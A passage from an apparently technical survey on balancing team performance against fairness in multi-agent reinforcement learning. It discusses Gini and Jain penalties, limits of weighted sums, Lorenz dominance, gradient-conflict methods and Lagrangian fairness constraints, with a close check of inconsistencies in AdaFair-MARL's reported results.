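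The effect of a given λ also depends on team size. If three robots have delivered four boxes each and one box then moves from one robot's count to another's, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.111. The same change in a team of ten raises it to only 0.045, so the penalty for this small imbalance is less than half as large. But when one robot does all the work, the coefficient is 0.667 in the team of three and 0.9 in the team of ten, so the penalty for extreme imbalance is larger in the larger team. Multiplying λ by a constant can't correct for both effects.

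Dividing the team reward by the highest reward the team could earn removes the units. A λ of 1 then means that lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.01 is worth giving up 1% of that highest reward. But designers often do not know the highest reward before training, and they still have to decide whether this trade-off is reasonable.

A weight from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another. FairSkillMARL's experiments used weights of 0, 1 and 4, while *AdaFair-MARL* gave its fixed-penalty baselines weights of 10 and 30. Raising the weight from 10 to 30 hardly changed how evenly the agents worked. Jain's index was 0.43 ± 0.14 at 10 and 0.47 ± 0.12 at 30. The paper suggests that agents may settle into specialized roles that earn a high task reward and keep those roles despite the penalty.

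### Policies that no weight selects

A weighted sum has a more fundamental limit, which remains even if the designer gets the scale right. Suppose a team could learn any of three policies. The last four columns show the team reward minus λ times the Gini coefficient.

| Policy | Team reward | Gini | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 9 | λ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 10 | 0.40 | 8.40 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 4.40 |
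| Intermediate | 8 | 0.25 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 5.75 | 4.50 |
| Even | 7 | 0.05 | 6.80 | 6.60 | 6.55 | 6.30 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since none of them beats another on both team performance and fairness. The lopsided policy scores highest when λ is below about 8.57, and the even policy does when λ is above that. The intermediate policy never scores highest, because it beats the even policy only when λ is below 5 and the lopsided policy only when λ is above 13.3.

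On a graph of reward against the Gini coefficient, a straight line from the even policy to the lopsided one passes through a reward of 8.71 at a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The intermediate policy has that Gini coefficient but earns only 8. It is on the Pareto front, but because it falls below the line, a weighted sum can't select it.

The team's behaviour therefore changes abruptly as the designer raises λ. When λ goes from 8.5 to 8.6, the best policy's Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and the team earns 30% less. Raising λ further changes nothing. A similar plateau could explain why tripling the weight had so little effect in *AdaFair-MARL*'s baselines, if the same kind of policy was best at both weights.

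Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. It starts in A and has three time intervals before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B, because driving from A to B takes one interval. Written as (rides in A, rides in B), the outcomes are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

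No choice of weights for the two neighbourhoods makes (1, 1) the best outcome. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the outcomes (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) score 3w, 1 and 2(1 − w). So (1, 1) beats (3, 0) only if w is below 1/3, and beats (0, 2) only if w is above 1/2.

A Gini penalty solves the taxi's problem. The total number of rides minus λ times the Gini coefficient is 3 − 0.5λ for (3, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the balanced outcome scores higher for any λ above 2. This works, when weights on the neighbourhoods do not, because the Gini coefficient is not a linear function of the two ride counts. But the new objective is still a weighted sum, now of team reward and the Gini coefficient, so if the front for those two quantities has a dent, no λ will select the outcomes inside it.

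Peng and colleagues instead maximize a nonlinear welfare function, such as the geometric mean of the rides, which is 1 for the balanced outcome and 0 for the others. Their algorithm bases its plans on the rewards accumulated so far and the time remaining, and it rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid to limit the number of cases. They prove that its expected welfare is close to the best possible, and that it runs in a reasonable time if the number of objectives is small and fixed.

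### What mixing policies can and cannot repair

A team can also reach outcomes between two policies by switching between them at random. If it follows the lopsided policy in 57% of episodes and the even policy in the rest, its average reward is 8.71 and its average Gini coefficient is 0.25. This is better than the intermediate policy, which earns 8 with the same coefficient. The designer has to choose the probability directly, because no value of λ favors one particular mixture. At the tipping point of 8.57 every mixture has the same score, and at any other value one of the pure policies is best.

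Mixing improves only the averages. If the taxi served only A on 40% of its runs and only B on the other 60%, each neighbourhood would average 1.2 rides, compared with 1 under the balanced plan, but every run would leave one neighbourhood without a taxi. *FairTest* (2026) tests trained teams for this kind of failure by searching for episodes with a low Jain's index, because a policy with a high average reward may still leave some agents with almost nothing in certain episodes.

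In a team, mixing also requires coordination. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) turns the earlier choice between a steady (5, 5) and a gamble on (11, 0) or (0, 11) into a game in which two agents each choose a or b. The result is (5, 5) if both choose b, (1, 1) if both choose a, and one of the two unequal outcomes if they choose differently. The gamble averages 5.5 for each objective only if the agents act on a shared random signal. If each flips its own coin, all four results are equally likely and the average falls to 4.25, which is worse than the 5 they get by always choosing b.

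In theory, randomization lets linear weights reach many more outcomes. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study joint policies for agents that each have several objectives, where no agent, acting alone, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that for every such joint policy, some set of positive weights, possibly different for each agent, makes each agent's policy a best response to the others.

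The proof fixes the other agents' policies and covers every average outcome that the remaining agent can reach, including by randomizing. These outcomes form a solid with flat faces and no dents, and every Pareto-optimal point of such a solid has the highest score under some set of positive weights. Other points can tie for that score, so the right weights do not guarantee that learning ends at the desired policy. As Lin and colleagues note, the result depends on the solver as well as the weights.

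Their theorem also assumes that each objective is an expected sum of rewards over the steps of an episode. A Gini penalty for each episode meets this condition if the state includes the agents' sub-task counts, but the Gini coefficient of the agents' long-run average contributions does not.

### Searching for a weight

The simplest way to choose the weight is a sweep, in which the designer trains a team at each of several weights, measures each team's reward and fairness, and picks one. The designer only has to choose a range of weights in advance, but testing ten weights with five training runs each takes 50 runs.

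A coarse sweep can also miss policies that are best only at weights between those tested. Among the robots' policies from the first section, delivering 4, 3 and 3 boxes is best only when λ is between 12.9 and 15. A sweep over 5, 10 and 20 would miss it, finding 6, 4 and 2 at the first two weights and 3, 3 and 3 at the last.

If training always found the best policy, raising the weight λ could never raise the Gini coefficient. Suppose policy X is best at a low weight and policy Y at a high one. If Y had the higher coefficient, it would need a higher reward before the penalty to beat X at the high weight. At the low weight, the penalty for its extra inequality would be smaller, so Y would have beaten X there too. If inequality rises with λ in a sweep, that is therefore a sign of chance variation or poor learning.

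*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* reports a similar irregularity in a sweep of α, a parameter that sets the shape of a welfare function instead of multiplying a penalty. In Harvest, higher values of α generally gave fairer outcomes, but one algorithm broke the pattern at α = 1.5. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of tuning the algorithm's other settings. In Cleanup, the number of apples that the same algorithm's agents ate dropped sharply during training at α = 1.5.

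Testing many fairness weights takes less computation when the weight is not used in training. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* adds its fairness term to the estimated values of actions, so a designer can in principle try a new weight without retraining. In one experiment, it varied the weight for each of 38 demographic features and plotted total efficiency against the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes. The calculation for all agents takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of agents, far less than comparing every joint action.

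A search can also use earlier results to choose the next weight. Suppose the robot team's designer has found 6, 4, 2 at a low weight and 3, 3, 3 at a high one. These policies score the same at λ = 13.5. Training at that weight should find 4, 3, 3, which scores 9.1 against 9.0 for each of the others. If no policy beats the two at the weight where they tie, none will beat both at any other weight between the low and high ones. For the lopsided and even policies, this search would stop after one attempt at λ = 8.57, without finding the intermediate policy.

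Adaptive weights have a fairly long history in multi-agent learning. Van Moffaert, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *A novel adaptive weight selection algorithm for multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied networks of smart cameras. Each camera learned from a weighted sum of its own reward signals, while the designer cared about trade-offs across the whole network. The learned behaviour did not change linearly with the weights, so good trade-offs were slow to find.

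Their algorithm adapts the weights as the cameras learn, with each process influencing the other. On many of the problems they tested, it explored the possible trade-offs faster than established schemes did, and the trade-offs it found were better and more varied. Neither of the two objectives in these tests concerned how evenly the cameras shared the work.

### Learning many policies and choosing afterwards

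A designer can train one neural network that takes the weight as an input, rather than a separate team for each weight. *MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) does this for teams that share a reward vector with one entry per objective. The program draws one weight at random for each training episode. A central critic estimates the team's return on each objective, and the agents learn actions that raise the weighted sum of these estimates. After training, the agents act according to the weight a user enters.

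The experiments tested the method on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. The objectives were forward speed and either low effort or height, not fairness. The table shows the average weighted score over a range of weights, with the standard deviation over ten training runs. The baseline was a set of separate policies, each trained for one of a few fixed weights.

| Robot | Agents | One network for all weights | Separate policies |
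|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 1,967 ± 261 | 887 ± 283 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1,638 ± 587 | 1,162 ± 337 |
| Hopper | 3 | 447 ± 225 | 158 ± 73 |
| Walker | 2 | 446 ± 338 | 149 ± 147 |

The single network was significantly better in six of seven configurations, three of which had only one agent. It also found more trade-offs. With two agents on HalfCheetah, it produced about 20 policies that did not dominate one another, compared with about 3 for the separate runs. However, the separate runs train one policy per weight, so they can't produce more policies than there are weights.

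The results depended heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. A version of the method with one critic, instead of two to guard against overestimates, scored only 108 ± 341 with six agents on HalfCheetah.

To use this approach for a Gini penalty, a designer would make fairness one entry of the reward vector and let the agents observe their sub-task counts. The limits of weighted sums would still apply. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly sampled linear weights can leave gaps when the Pareto front is non-convex, so a user who gradually changed the fairness weight would still see the team jump from an uneven division of work to an even one.

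Siddique and colleagues' 2025 journal article on fair Pareto-optimal policies replaces the weighted sum with the generalized Gini welfare function. Their network also takes weights as an input, so the user chooses how strongly to favour whoever is worst off.

The article states that for any such function, at least one fairest policy is also best for some fixed linear weights. The taxi example shows that this holds only if policies can randomize. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the generalized Gini function scores (3, 0) at 0.75, (0, 2) at 0.5 and (1, 1) at 1. The outcome (1, 1) scores highest, but it is the only one of the three that no linear weights select. A random mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 2) that averages (1.2, 1.2) scores 1.2 and restores the claim, but it leaves one neighbourhood without a taxi on every run.

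Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of their method, each with a single learner and five training runs. The tasks were balancing the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and choosing advertisements for seven products. These versions had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks, which is partly to be expected because they were the only methods trained on that score.

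The most advanced version, which also randomized and took past rewards into account, had the highest welfare score in resource gathering but a higher coefficient of variation than the other two. It collected more in total, which outweighed the extra inequality in the welfare function.

Lin and colleagues postpone the choice of weights further. Their example is traffic signals, where the right balance between throughput and fairness to different queues may differ between peak and off-peak hours. In their algorithm, the agents first explore without any weights and are rewarded for visiting situations the program can't yet predict well. The program builds a model of the environment from this experience and later computes a joint policy for whatever weights a user requests. The algorithm's guarantee assumes the program can solve the resulting games exactly, which can take a lot of computation.

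### Keeping only policies that are fair in the Lorenz sense

A long list of policies may include many that nobody concerned with fairness would want. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) remove these before anyone chooses. They sort each policy's outcomes from smallest to largest, compute running totals, and discard any policy that another Lorenz-dominates. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

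| Boxes per robot | Running totals | Lorenz-dominated by |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 2, 6, 12 | none |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 10 | none |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 1, 4, 9 | all the others |

Lorenz dominance removes the policy 3, 3, 3, although it is on the Pareto front for total output and the Gini coefficient. Any generalized Gini welfare function is a sum, with positive weights, of the running totals that Lorenz dominance compares, so it always ranks a dominating policy above the one it dominates. A designer can therefore discard dominated policies before choosing the function's weights.

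The Lorenz test can rule out most Pareto-optimal policies. Michailidis and colleagues describe a problem from earlier work in which a series of yes-or-no decisions determines how two parties split a fixed total. With ten decisions there are 1,024 possible splits, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0), and all are Pareto-optimal. Only (511, 512) and (512, 511) remain after the Lorenz test. In other problems, the number of remaining policies can still grow exponentially.

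Under Lorenz dominance, an outcome that leaves one party with nothing can remain undominated if its total is high enough. For example, starting from the smaller share, the running totals of (8, 0) are 0 and 8, and those of (3, 4) are 3 and 7, so neither outcome dominates the other.

Michailidis and colleagues also let the user relax the test with a parameter between 0 and 1, which they call λ although it is not a penalty weight. At 0, the test is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At 1, it compares the sorted outcomes without adding them up, which removes far fewer policies. Values in between combine the two. For example, (5, 4) eliminates (8, 0) only if the parameter is at most 0.25. Raising the parameter can only add policies to the list, so a user can start with the strictest test and relax it gradually.

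The learning algorithm trains one network to reach any of the surviving outcomes on request. The network's inputs are the current state, the desired return for each party and the desired number of steps. It learns by imitating stored episodes that came close to the Lorenz front, and the program then requests slightly higher returns to produce better episodes. Because extreme outcomes like (8, 0) make poor targets, one version of the algorithm takes the stored episode with the highest total, divides that total equally among the parties, and keeps the episodes closest to this equal split.

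Michailidis and colleagues tested the algorithm on designing public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with residents divided into two to ten groups by local house prices. A single learner extended a line across a map, and its reward for each group was the share of that group's travel demand that the line met. They report better results than established methods, especially with many groups. The method has not yet been shown to divide work among several learners that each see only part of the environment.

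### Adjusting gradients that conflict

Kim and Sycara try to avoid a fixed weight on fairness by changing how each agent learns. In their method, FCGrad, an agent estimates both its own return and the average return of all agents. For each, it computes a gradient, the direction in which to change its policy to raise that return fastest. It then uses both gradients to update its policy.

- If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them, with weight β on the average return and 1 − β on its own.
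- If they conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other.

Suppose an agent's own gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient of the average return is (−2, 0). They conflict because their first coordinates have opposite signs. If the agent is doing worse than average, it sets the first coordinate of its own gradient to zero and moves in the direction (0, 1). A small step then raises its own return and leaves the average almost unchanged.

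Both quantities are returns in the same units, so the method doesn't need to convert a Gini coefficient into boxes. Kim and Sycara prove that small enough steps do not reduce either return, and that the gap between the two closes if conflicts keep arising. They acknowledge that conflicts may stop arising in practice, and that β can affect whether this happens.

The experiments used four training runs per method in three games. In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins suit one of two agents. In Cleanup and Harvest, some of the four agents start closer to the apples than others. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.

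| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad had the lowest inequality in Coins and Cleanup. In Harvest, inequity aversion led to slightly less inequality, but its agents earned little. In all three games, the worst-off agent earned a higher return with FCGrad than with the other methods. In Cleanup, FCGrad also roughly matched the average return of agents trained only to maximize that average.

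The designer still had to set β. Kim and Sycara used 0.5 in Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest, where they found the best results between 0.7 and 0.8. The "weighted sum" row gives the results for these weights without the rule for conflicts. In Cleanup, the weighted sum alone reduced inequality from 0.558 to 0.266, and the conflict rule lowered it only a little further. The rule contributed more in Harvest.

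Like inequity aversion, FCGrad needs individual rewards. Under a shared team reward, each agent's return equals the average return, so the gradients of the two never conflict. Kim and Sycara did not test FCGrad on sub-task counts.

### Who should choose the weight

For a team of machines, the owner can reasonably choose λ, and may be able to calculate it. If uneven use wears out some robots early, the owner can measure the cost of the inequality in repairs and compare it with the value of the extra boxes.

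When the agents stand for people, repair costs can't determine how much performance to give up for fairness. An engineer can report that lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.1 means losing four successful treatments in a hundred, but has no special authority to decide whether that is worthwhile. The staff bear the workload and the patients are harmed when treatments fail, so the decision belongs to them, or to managers accountable to both. Fixing λ before training tends to leave the decision with the engineer. Michailidis and colleagues similarly warn that a single reward function chosen in advance can rule out policies that decision-makers might have preferred.

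The remedies differ in what they ask of whoever decides.

| Remedy | What the person must supply |
|---|---|
| Fixed λ | An exchange rate between reward and the Gini coefficient, before seeing any results |
| Sweep or adaptive search | A choice among the trained teams |
| Network that takes the weight as an input | A weight, which the person can revise after seeing how the team behaves |
| Lorenz dominance | Agreement that it does not matter which party gets which share, then a choice among the remaining policies |
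| FCGrad | A value of β, and acceptance of equal returns as the goal |

Choosing among trained teams is probably the easiest of these tasks for people outside the field, because they can compare success rates and workloads directly. This works only if they see the spread across episodes as well as the averages, and if the teams they choose from include the compromises they might want. The condition for Lorenz dominance is harder to accept in a hospital, where it may matter a lot whether a specialist or a trainee does most of the work.

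Many people would find it more natural to name a limit than an exchange rate. A head nurse may not know how many treatments a tenth of a Gini point is worth, but may be quite sure that nobody should do more than half of the chest compressions. A limit can also select policies that no λ can. If the team must maximize its reward while keeping its Gini coefficient at or below 0.3, the best of the three policies is the intermediate one, with a reward of 8 and a coefficient of 0.25.

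## Requiring a level of fairness instead of weighting it

With a fairness constraint, the designer sets a limit like the head nurse's on how uneven the agents' work may be, for example by requiring a Jain's index of at least 0.85. The program then maximizes the team's return among the policies that meet this requirement. The usual methods still subtract a weighted penalty, but they adjust the weight during training. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the team violates the constraint and falls while the team meets it.

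### How the multiplier changes

Let F be Jain's index of the agents' task counts and τ the required level. The agents train on the reward

R − λ(τ − F)

and the program regularly replaces the multiplier λ with

λ + η(τ − F)

or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves.

Suppose that τ = 0.85, λ = 5 and η = 1, and that the three robots deliver 8, 3 and 1 boxes. Jain's index is 0.65, which is 0.20 too low, so the team scores 12 − 5 × 0.20 = 11 and the multiplier rises to 5.2. If the robots deliver 5, 4 and 3 boxes after training with this heavier penalty, the index is 0.96, which is 0.11 more than required, and the multiplier falls to 5.09.

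If the team meets the requirement without any pressure, the multiplier settles at 0. Otherwise, the multiplier stays positive and the index settles at exactly the required level, τ. A positive multiplier alongside an index well above τ is a sign that something is wrong, because the multiplier should still be falling.

The final multiplier also measures the trade-off between fairness and team performance. If it settles at 5, raising the required index by 0.01 would lower team performance by about 0.05 boxes. The designer no longer has to choose this exchange rate in advance, but can use it afterwards to decide whether the requirement was too strict.

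### When the multiplier never settles

Between updates, the agents maximize a weighted sum, so the method has the same limits as other weighted sums. If the Gini coefficient can be at most 0.3, the best of the previous section's three policies is the intermediate one (reward 8, Gini coefficient 0.25), but no weight gives that policy the highest weighted sum.

A multiplier method would therefore alternate between the lopsided policy (reward 10, Gini coefficient 0.40) and the even one (reward 7, Gini coefficient 0.05). While the multiplier λ is below 8.57, the lopsided policy scores highest and exceeds the limit by 0.10, so λ rises. Once λ passes 8.57, the even policy scores highest and is 0.25 below the limit, so λ falls two and a half times as fast as it rose. In the long run, the team follows the lopsided policy for five updates out of seven. The team's average Gini coefficient is 0.3 and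 its average reward is 9.14, but the policy in place when training stops either breaks the limit or earns only 7.

The duality gap is the difference between 9.14 and the 8 that the best permitted policy achieves. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single learner that can choose from a broad enough class of randomized policies. Such a learner can mix the lopsided and even policies in the right proportions.

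Teams are harder because their members usually randomize independently. Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle. In each round, each robot enters or waits, and the team earns 1 if exactly one enters. The designer requires each robot to enter in at least 40% of rounds. With a shared coin, they could split the rounds equally and earn 1 every time. If each decides independently, the most they can earn is an average of 0.6 per round, with one robot always entering and the other entering 40% of the time.

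A multiplier method would switch between two policies that both break the requirement, because in each, one robot always enters and the other always waits. Robots that can see who entered last could alternate without flipping a coin, so observing the division of work can help here too.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such gaps can occur in teams of independently acting agents, and they construct an example with a gap of 0.75. Their guarantee for the multiplier method allows a constraint violation that depends on the size of the gap and doesn't shrink with more training. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a related class of games, where they describe multiplier methods as potentially unsafe.

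Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm that works on the policies directly, without a multiplier. In one of their examples, this algorithm finds the best policy, while the multiplier method always produces policies that violate the constraint. The multiplier method does better in another example.

### AdaFair-MARL

*AdaFair-MARL*, first posted in November 2025, uses a multiplier to train FairSkillMARL's simulated hospital teams. The program counts each agent's completed sub-tasks, but not movement or waiting, and requires Jain's index of these running counts to be at least τ. At each iteration, it trains the agents with the current multiplier, runs some episodes to estimate the violation, and changes the multiplier by 0.01 times that estimate. The multiplier can't exceed 20.

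The experiments used three specialized agents on the rescue-breath task, with 1.25 million training steps and five runs per setting. The agents learned with QMIX, which resembles VDN but combines their value estimates more flexibly. The last column gives the share of test episodes that met the threshold.

| Method | Success rate | Multiplier or weight | Jain's index | Threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
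| QMIX alone | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 10 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 30 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | – |
| τ = 0.55 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.65 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.99 |
| τ = 0.85 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 0.99 |

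With three agents, an index of 0.33 means that one agent does nearly everything. The strictest setting raised the index to 0.93, roughly the level of a team whose members complete 5, 4 and 2.5 sub-tasks. The team still succeeded in 86% of episodes. If the figures are right, this effect is much larger than any in the FairSkillMARL experiments.

The lower thresholds allow very uneven contributions. Two agents that split all the work equally and leave the third idle have an index of 0.667, which satisfies both τ = 0.55 and τ = 0.65. At 0.75, every agent has to contribute, but one can do three times as much as each of the others. At 0.85, counts of 3, 2 and 1 still meet the threshold.

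### Do the figures fit together?

The central claim is that teams met their thresholds in 99% to 100% of test episodes. At τ = 0.75, this contradicts the published average index of 0.67 if both figures come from the same episodes. If 99% of episodes scored at least 0.75 and the rest had the lowest possible score, the average would be at least about 0.746. The published average at τ = 0.65 is also slightly too low, at 0.64.

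The standard deviations raise the same problem. If every episode at τ = 0.55 met the threshold and the average was 0.60, the standard deviation could not exceed about 0.15, whether the paper calculated it across runs or across episodes, but the published value is 0.28. The row for QMIX alone has an average of 0.33, which is the minimum for three agents, so there should be almost no variation, but the table gives ± 0.10.

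One possible explanation is that the columns measure different things. The training constraint sums the violation over all steps of an episode, whereas the published index uses the final counts. If the program treats a team that has not yet done anything as perfectly fair, a slow start can offset uneven work later. For example, 20 idle steps with an index of 1 and 30 steps with an index of 0.6 average 0.76, so a program that checked this average would count the episode as meeting τ = 0.75 even though its final index is 0.6. However, *AdaFair-MARL* defines the last column by each episode's index, not by an average over steps.

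It is also puzzling that the multiplier stayed at its cap of 20 in all five runs at τ = 0.85. The team's average index of 0.93 exceeds the requirement by 0.08. At the published step size, with one update per environment step, this surplus should bring the multiplier down to 0 in about 25,000 steps, or 2% of the training.

Here too, the difference between measuring the index over all steps and at the final step may be responsible. A team that shares work as evenly as possible has an index of 0.333 after the first sub-task and 0.667 after the second. If sub-tasks come at regular intervals, its average index over the first six is 0.80 and does not pass 0.85 until the ninth. Discounting gives the early values more weight. The constraint may therefore have been impossible to meet in a short task, so that the multiplier kept rising however evenly the agents shared the work.

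### An adaptive 20 against a fixed 30

Once the multiplier reaches 20 and stays there, it is a fixed weight, so it is unclear why it produced an index of 0.93 when a fixed weight of 30 produced only 0.47.

The result is more surprising because the two penalties use different measures. The fixed penalty comes from FairSkillMARL, in which Ekpo and colleagues combine the Gini coefficient with a skill term. When one of three agents does all the work, a pure Gini penalty with a weight of 30 subtracts 20 points from the team's score. With a weight of 20 on Jain's index, the same team scores 13.3 points less than a team that shares the work equally. For milder inequality, the Gini coefficient is further from its ideal value than Jain's index is. The skill term could weaken the fixed penalty, but *AdaFair-MARL* does not report the term's weight.

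Starting with a light penalty might help, since agents could learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy, but this depends on how quickly the multiplier rises. Suppose one agent does all the work. With an update after every environment step, as the text describes, the multiplier would go from 0 to 20 in about 3,900 steps, or only 77 episodes. If the program instead updates it once per episode by the average violation, the rise would take about 15% of the training, and the light early penalty could matter.

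How episodes end may also play a part. If an episode stops when the team succeeds, a fixed penalty at every step rewards finishing quickly, even if one agent does the work. This would fit the rise in the success rate from 0.83 to 0.90 as the fixed weight grew. Under the adaptive reward, a team above the threshold receives a bonus at each step, so it has less incentive to finish quickly and more to stay balanced. A run with a fixed weight of 20 on the same Jain term would show whether adapting the multiplier matters.

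The statistical tests are inconclusive. Using the Mann-Whitney test, *AdaFair-MARL* reports significant differences from fixed-penalty baselines for τ = 0.65 (p = 0.002) and τ = 0.85 (p = 0.001), but not for τ = 0.55 or τ = 0.75. With five runs on each side, this test can't give a p-value below 0.004, so the comparison must have pooled baselines with different weights.

### The first version and the theory

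The work first appeared as *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation* (Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues, 2025). For that version, they trained teams for 700,000 steps and averaged three runs, although one passage mentions four. Its figures differ considerably from the current ones.

| Setting | Index, first version | Threshold met, first version | Index, current version |
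|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 10 | 0.33 | – | 0.43 |
| Fixed weight 30 | – | – | 0.47 |
| Fixed weight 50 | 0.33 | – | – |
| τ = 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| τ = 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| τ = 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the first version, the index fell as the threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.75, then doubled at 0.85. It also conflicted more with the share of episodes that met the threshold. If 95% of episodes had met τ = 0.75, the average would have been at least 0.73, not 0.44. In both versions, τ = 0.85 produces far more even work than the fixed penalties do, so this is the most credible of the results.

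Ekpo and colleagues also state that the process converges to a policy that meets the constraint if there are finitely many policies and the program finds the best one at every update. The lopsided, intermediate and even policies are a counterexample, because the process alternates forever even though there are only three policies and the even one meets the limit comfortably. This argument does not depend on the choice of inequality measure.

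The current version uses geometry instead. If the three counts are the coordinates of an arrow, Jain's index is the squared cosine of the angle between that arrow and the direction of equal counts. A threshold of 0.85 keeps the arrow within about 23 degrees of that direction. The permitted arrows form a convex cone, so the average of any two permitted divisions is also permitted.

This does not make training convex, however. A neural network's parameters affect the counts in complicated ways, and averaging the parameters of two fair teams can produce an unfair one. The theorem in *AdaFair-MARL* assumes that the team's return and the constraint are well-behaved functions of the parameters. The paper acknowledges that neural policies typically don't meet this assumption, so it relies on experiments to show that the method meets its thresholds.

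### A tolerance band around the mean

Nguyen and colleagues object to constraints on the Gini coefficient or Jain's index because a single measure of dispersion doesn't show which agents are affected. They instead accept small differences and consider only agents outside a tolerance band around the mean. An agent's excess is how far it falls outside the band.

If three robots deliver 6, 4 and 2 boxes, their mean is 4, and a tolerance of 25% gives a band from 3 to 5. The first and third robots each have an excess of 1, and the second has none. The Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE) is half the sum of the gaps between each agent's excess and the average excess. Here the average excess is 2/3 and the gaps are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the MRE is 2/3.

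Nguyen and colleagues interpret the MRE as the amount that must move between agents to bring everyone back into the band. In the example, moving one box from the busiest robot to the least busy does this, so the MRE should be 1. The formula gives a different number because it measures how far the excesses are from being equal, not how far they are from zero.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two divisions. The table uses a tolerance of 20%.

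| Outcomes | Excess | MRE | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10, 5, 5, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A division that gives two agents nothing and two agents 10 each has a perfect MRE of 0. Transferring 5 from a rich agent to a poor one makes the division more equal but raises the MRE to 4. This contradicts the paper's proposition that more equal divisions never have a higher MRE. The measure is useless for two agents because both are always equally far from the mean, so the MRE is always 0.

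A later proposition defines excess differently, counting only outcomes above the band. With this definition and a tolerance of 1, the first two divisions score 4 and 3, so the more equal one does better. But the training procedure refers to the relative band of the first definition.

### Does the measure identify agents?

Nguyen and colleagues describe the MRE as identity-aware, but swapping the agents' names changes neither it nor the Gini coefficient. Swapping names also doesn't change the paper's index of which agents fall outside the band, because the index equals 1 minus the share of the team outside the band.

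The constraint applies to the average MRE over episodes, so, like a per-episode Gini penalty, it can't distinguish permanent disadvantage from turn-taking.

A separate signal does depend on which agents are outside the band. After each episode, the program divides each agent's excess by the number of agents outside the band, multiplies the result by λ, and subtracts it from that agent's score. For 6, 4 and 2 boxes and λ = 2, the first and third robots each lose 1 and the middle robot loses nothing. This is more precise than a penalty on the whole team, but the busiest and least busy robots receive the same penalty, so it doesn't show whether a robot should do more or less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the mean.

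Another option is to give every agent its own constraint. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has a multiplier that rises after an episode in which the agent falls below its required level. A hospital could use this to require a minimum contribution from each worker. But the method averages the multipliers when the agents choose actions, so at that stage it no longer distinguishes one neglected agent from another.

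### Job scheduling with the new constraint

The Equity-Lagrangian Dual (ELD) method enforces the MRE constraint. The designer sets a budget for the average MRE. Every few episodes, the program raises the multiplier if the team exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. Updating the multiplier more slowly than the policies is meant to reduce oscillation. ELD can be added to existing algorithms without changing their neural networks.

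In job scheduling, Nguyen and colleagues added ELD to four methods and ran each version 100 times. Two of the methods were the reruns of SOTO and the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), which had shared the resource much less evenly than in their original papers. The COMA algorithm compares each agent's action with the alternatives the agent could have taken.

| Method | Utilization | Least | Most | CV | MRE |
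|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 17.58 |
| COMA with ELD | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.46 |
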